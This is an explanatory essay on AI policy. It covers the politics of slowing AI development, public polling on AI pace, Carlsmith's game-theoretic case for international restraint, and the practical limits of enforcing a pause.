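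Societies seem to respond more to how visible a loss is than to how large it is. A patient who dies waiting for a vaccine doesn't know which trial would have saved them. Regulators have little reason to give less visible losses more weight, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but not for rejecting something that would have gone well.

*Concentration* matters because a billion-dollar loss is more likely to provoke lobbying when it falls on one company than when it is split among a billion people. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which no electricity company can sell, and Pfizer would have earned little extra by delivering its vaccine two months earlier.

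A rule that keeps humans in charge of AI research would cost the average person little at first, about $300 a year in the earlier example of a two-month delay. But the companies that lost their lead would notice immediately, and so would a rival state that gained from their loss. In those two respects, the rule looks more like the weapons ban than the limits on crops.

Governments could reduce the companies' resistance the way Europe kept its livestock farmers content. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, for example, would let developers sell their newest models while keeping those models out of AI research. This would not help with a military rival, and AI is harder to inspect than nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI looks much like one updating a search engine. Also, two reactors are only about twice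 as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger everybody.

### What voters say about slowing down

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey that asked 2,140 adults whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-four per cent said too fast and 8% said too slowly. The share saying too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports another September poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

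These questions don't mention any disadvantage of slowing down. Vigers and Lall describe a Gallup survey that did in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup asked whether the government should keep its rules on safe AI and secure data "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or put speed first and accept fewer rules. Of the respondents, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

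Support for stopping advanced AI development depends heavily on the alternative. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat having no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Many people who support a pause would therefore probably settle for a rule that let development continue under supervision.

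In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, the share who wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but half still preferred limits. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found in April that a majority of registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

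None of these questions measures how much people would give up to slow AI down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most adults also consider economic growth highly important for AI policy. Voters may also come to see slower AI as a larger sacrifice, since the share of the public expecting AI to benefit growth rose from 47% in autumn 2025 to 59% the following summer (Just Capital, 2026). Pollsters could learn more by asking people whether they would give up $300 a year, or wait two years longer for a cancer treatment, in exchange for slower AI.

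### Carlsmith's case for restraint, and its limits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that societies should at least acquire the ability to slow AI down. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His basic argument is that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and a society that can't slow down has no plan if that time runs out.

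Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by enough. The reduction needed is about 1 percentage point for readers who care mainly about people alive today and about 0.1 points for those who care mainly about humanity's survival. Jones's parameters imply 0.6 points, which is between the two.

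Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only people alive today, finds at most a few years of delay worthwhile. In both calculations, how fast the danger falls matters more than how large it is. A 99% risk doesn't justify waiting if waiting doesn't reduce it, and a regulator who insists on near-certainty before allowing progress may keep people waiting too long.

Carlsmith also questions the assumption that rivals must race. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of extinction, the risk is 60% if its rival builds it first, and it is 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 points of risk. Give a world led by the country itself a value of one, a world led by its rival a value of w, and a shared outcome the average of the two. Going slowly together is then better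 than rushing alone if

0.9 × (1 + w) / 2 > 0.5

which is true whenever w is above 0.11. Unless a country thinks a world led by its rival would be almost as bad as extinction, it should hold back as long as it trusts the rival to do the same. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. The outcome depends on trust, and the Soviet scientists who didn't believe Nixon show how easily it can fail. It also fails if one side does not believe in the danger, since that side will rush whatever the other does.

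The main practical objection is that governments can't easily detect improvements in algorithms, even though they can count chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half years. Chan and colleagues use a faster rate, a halving every 4.5 months, which shortens these times to 15 and 30 months. A secret project would probably take longer than these estimates, because it would have fewer researchers and less computing for experiments.

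Approving new systems would also be harder internationally. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. An international regulator would need staff whom both Washington and Beijing trusted with their best algorithms. If the two governments instead pooled their research, or one enforced the rules on everyone, a few people might gain dangerous power over AI. Democracies could also lose their lead over authoritarian states, perhaps permanently.

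Carlsmith concludes that restraint is worth serious effort, and that a large coalition could probably sustain it for at least a few years but would struggle to do so for decades. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns instead that a pause might never end. The history of genetically modified crops makes that worry reasonable where no powerful group wants the restriction lifted. Many powerful groups would want a restriction on AI research lifted, so it seems more likely to end too early than too late.

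Carlsmith expects that relying on AI tools instead of agents would give up more benefits than supporters of this approach hope, and regards it as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence. Making it permanent would require permanent enforcement, and the loss would keep growing for as long as agents could have done more.
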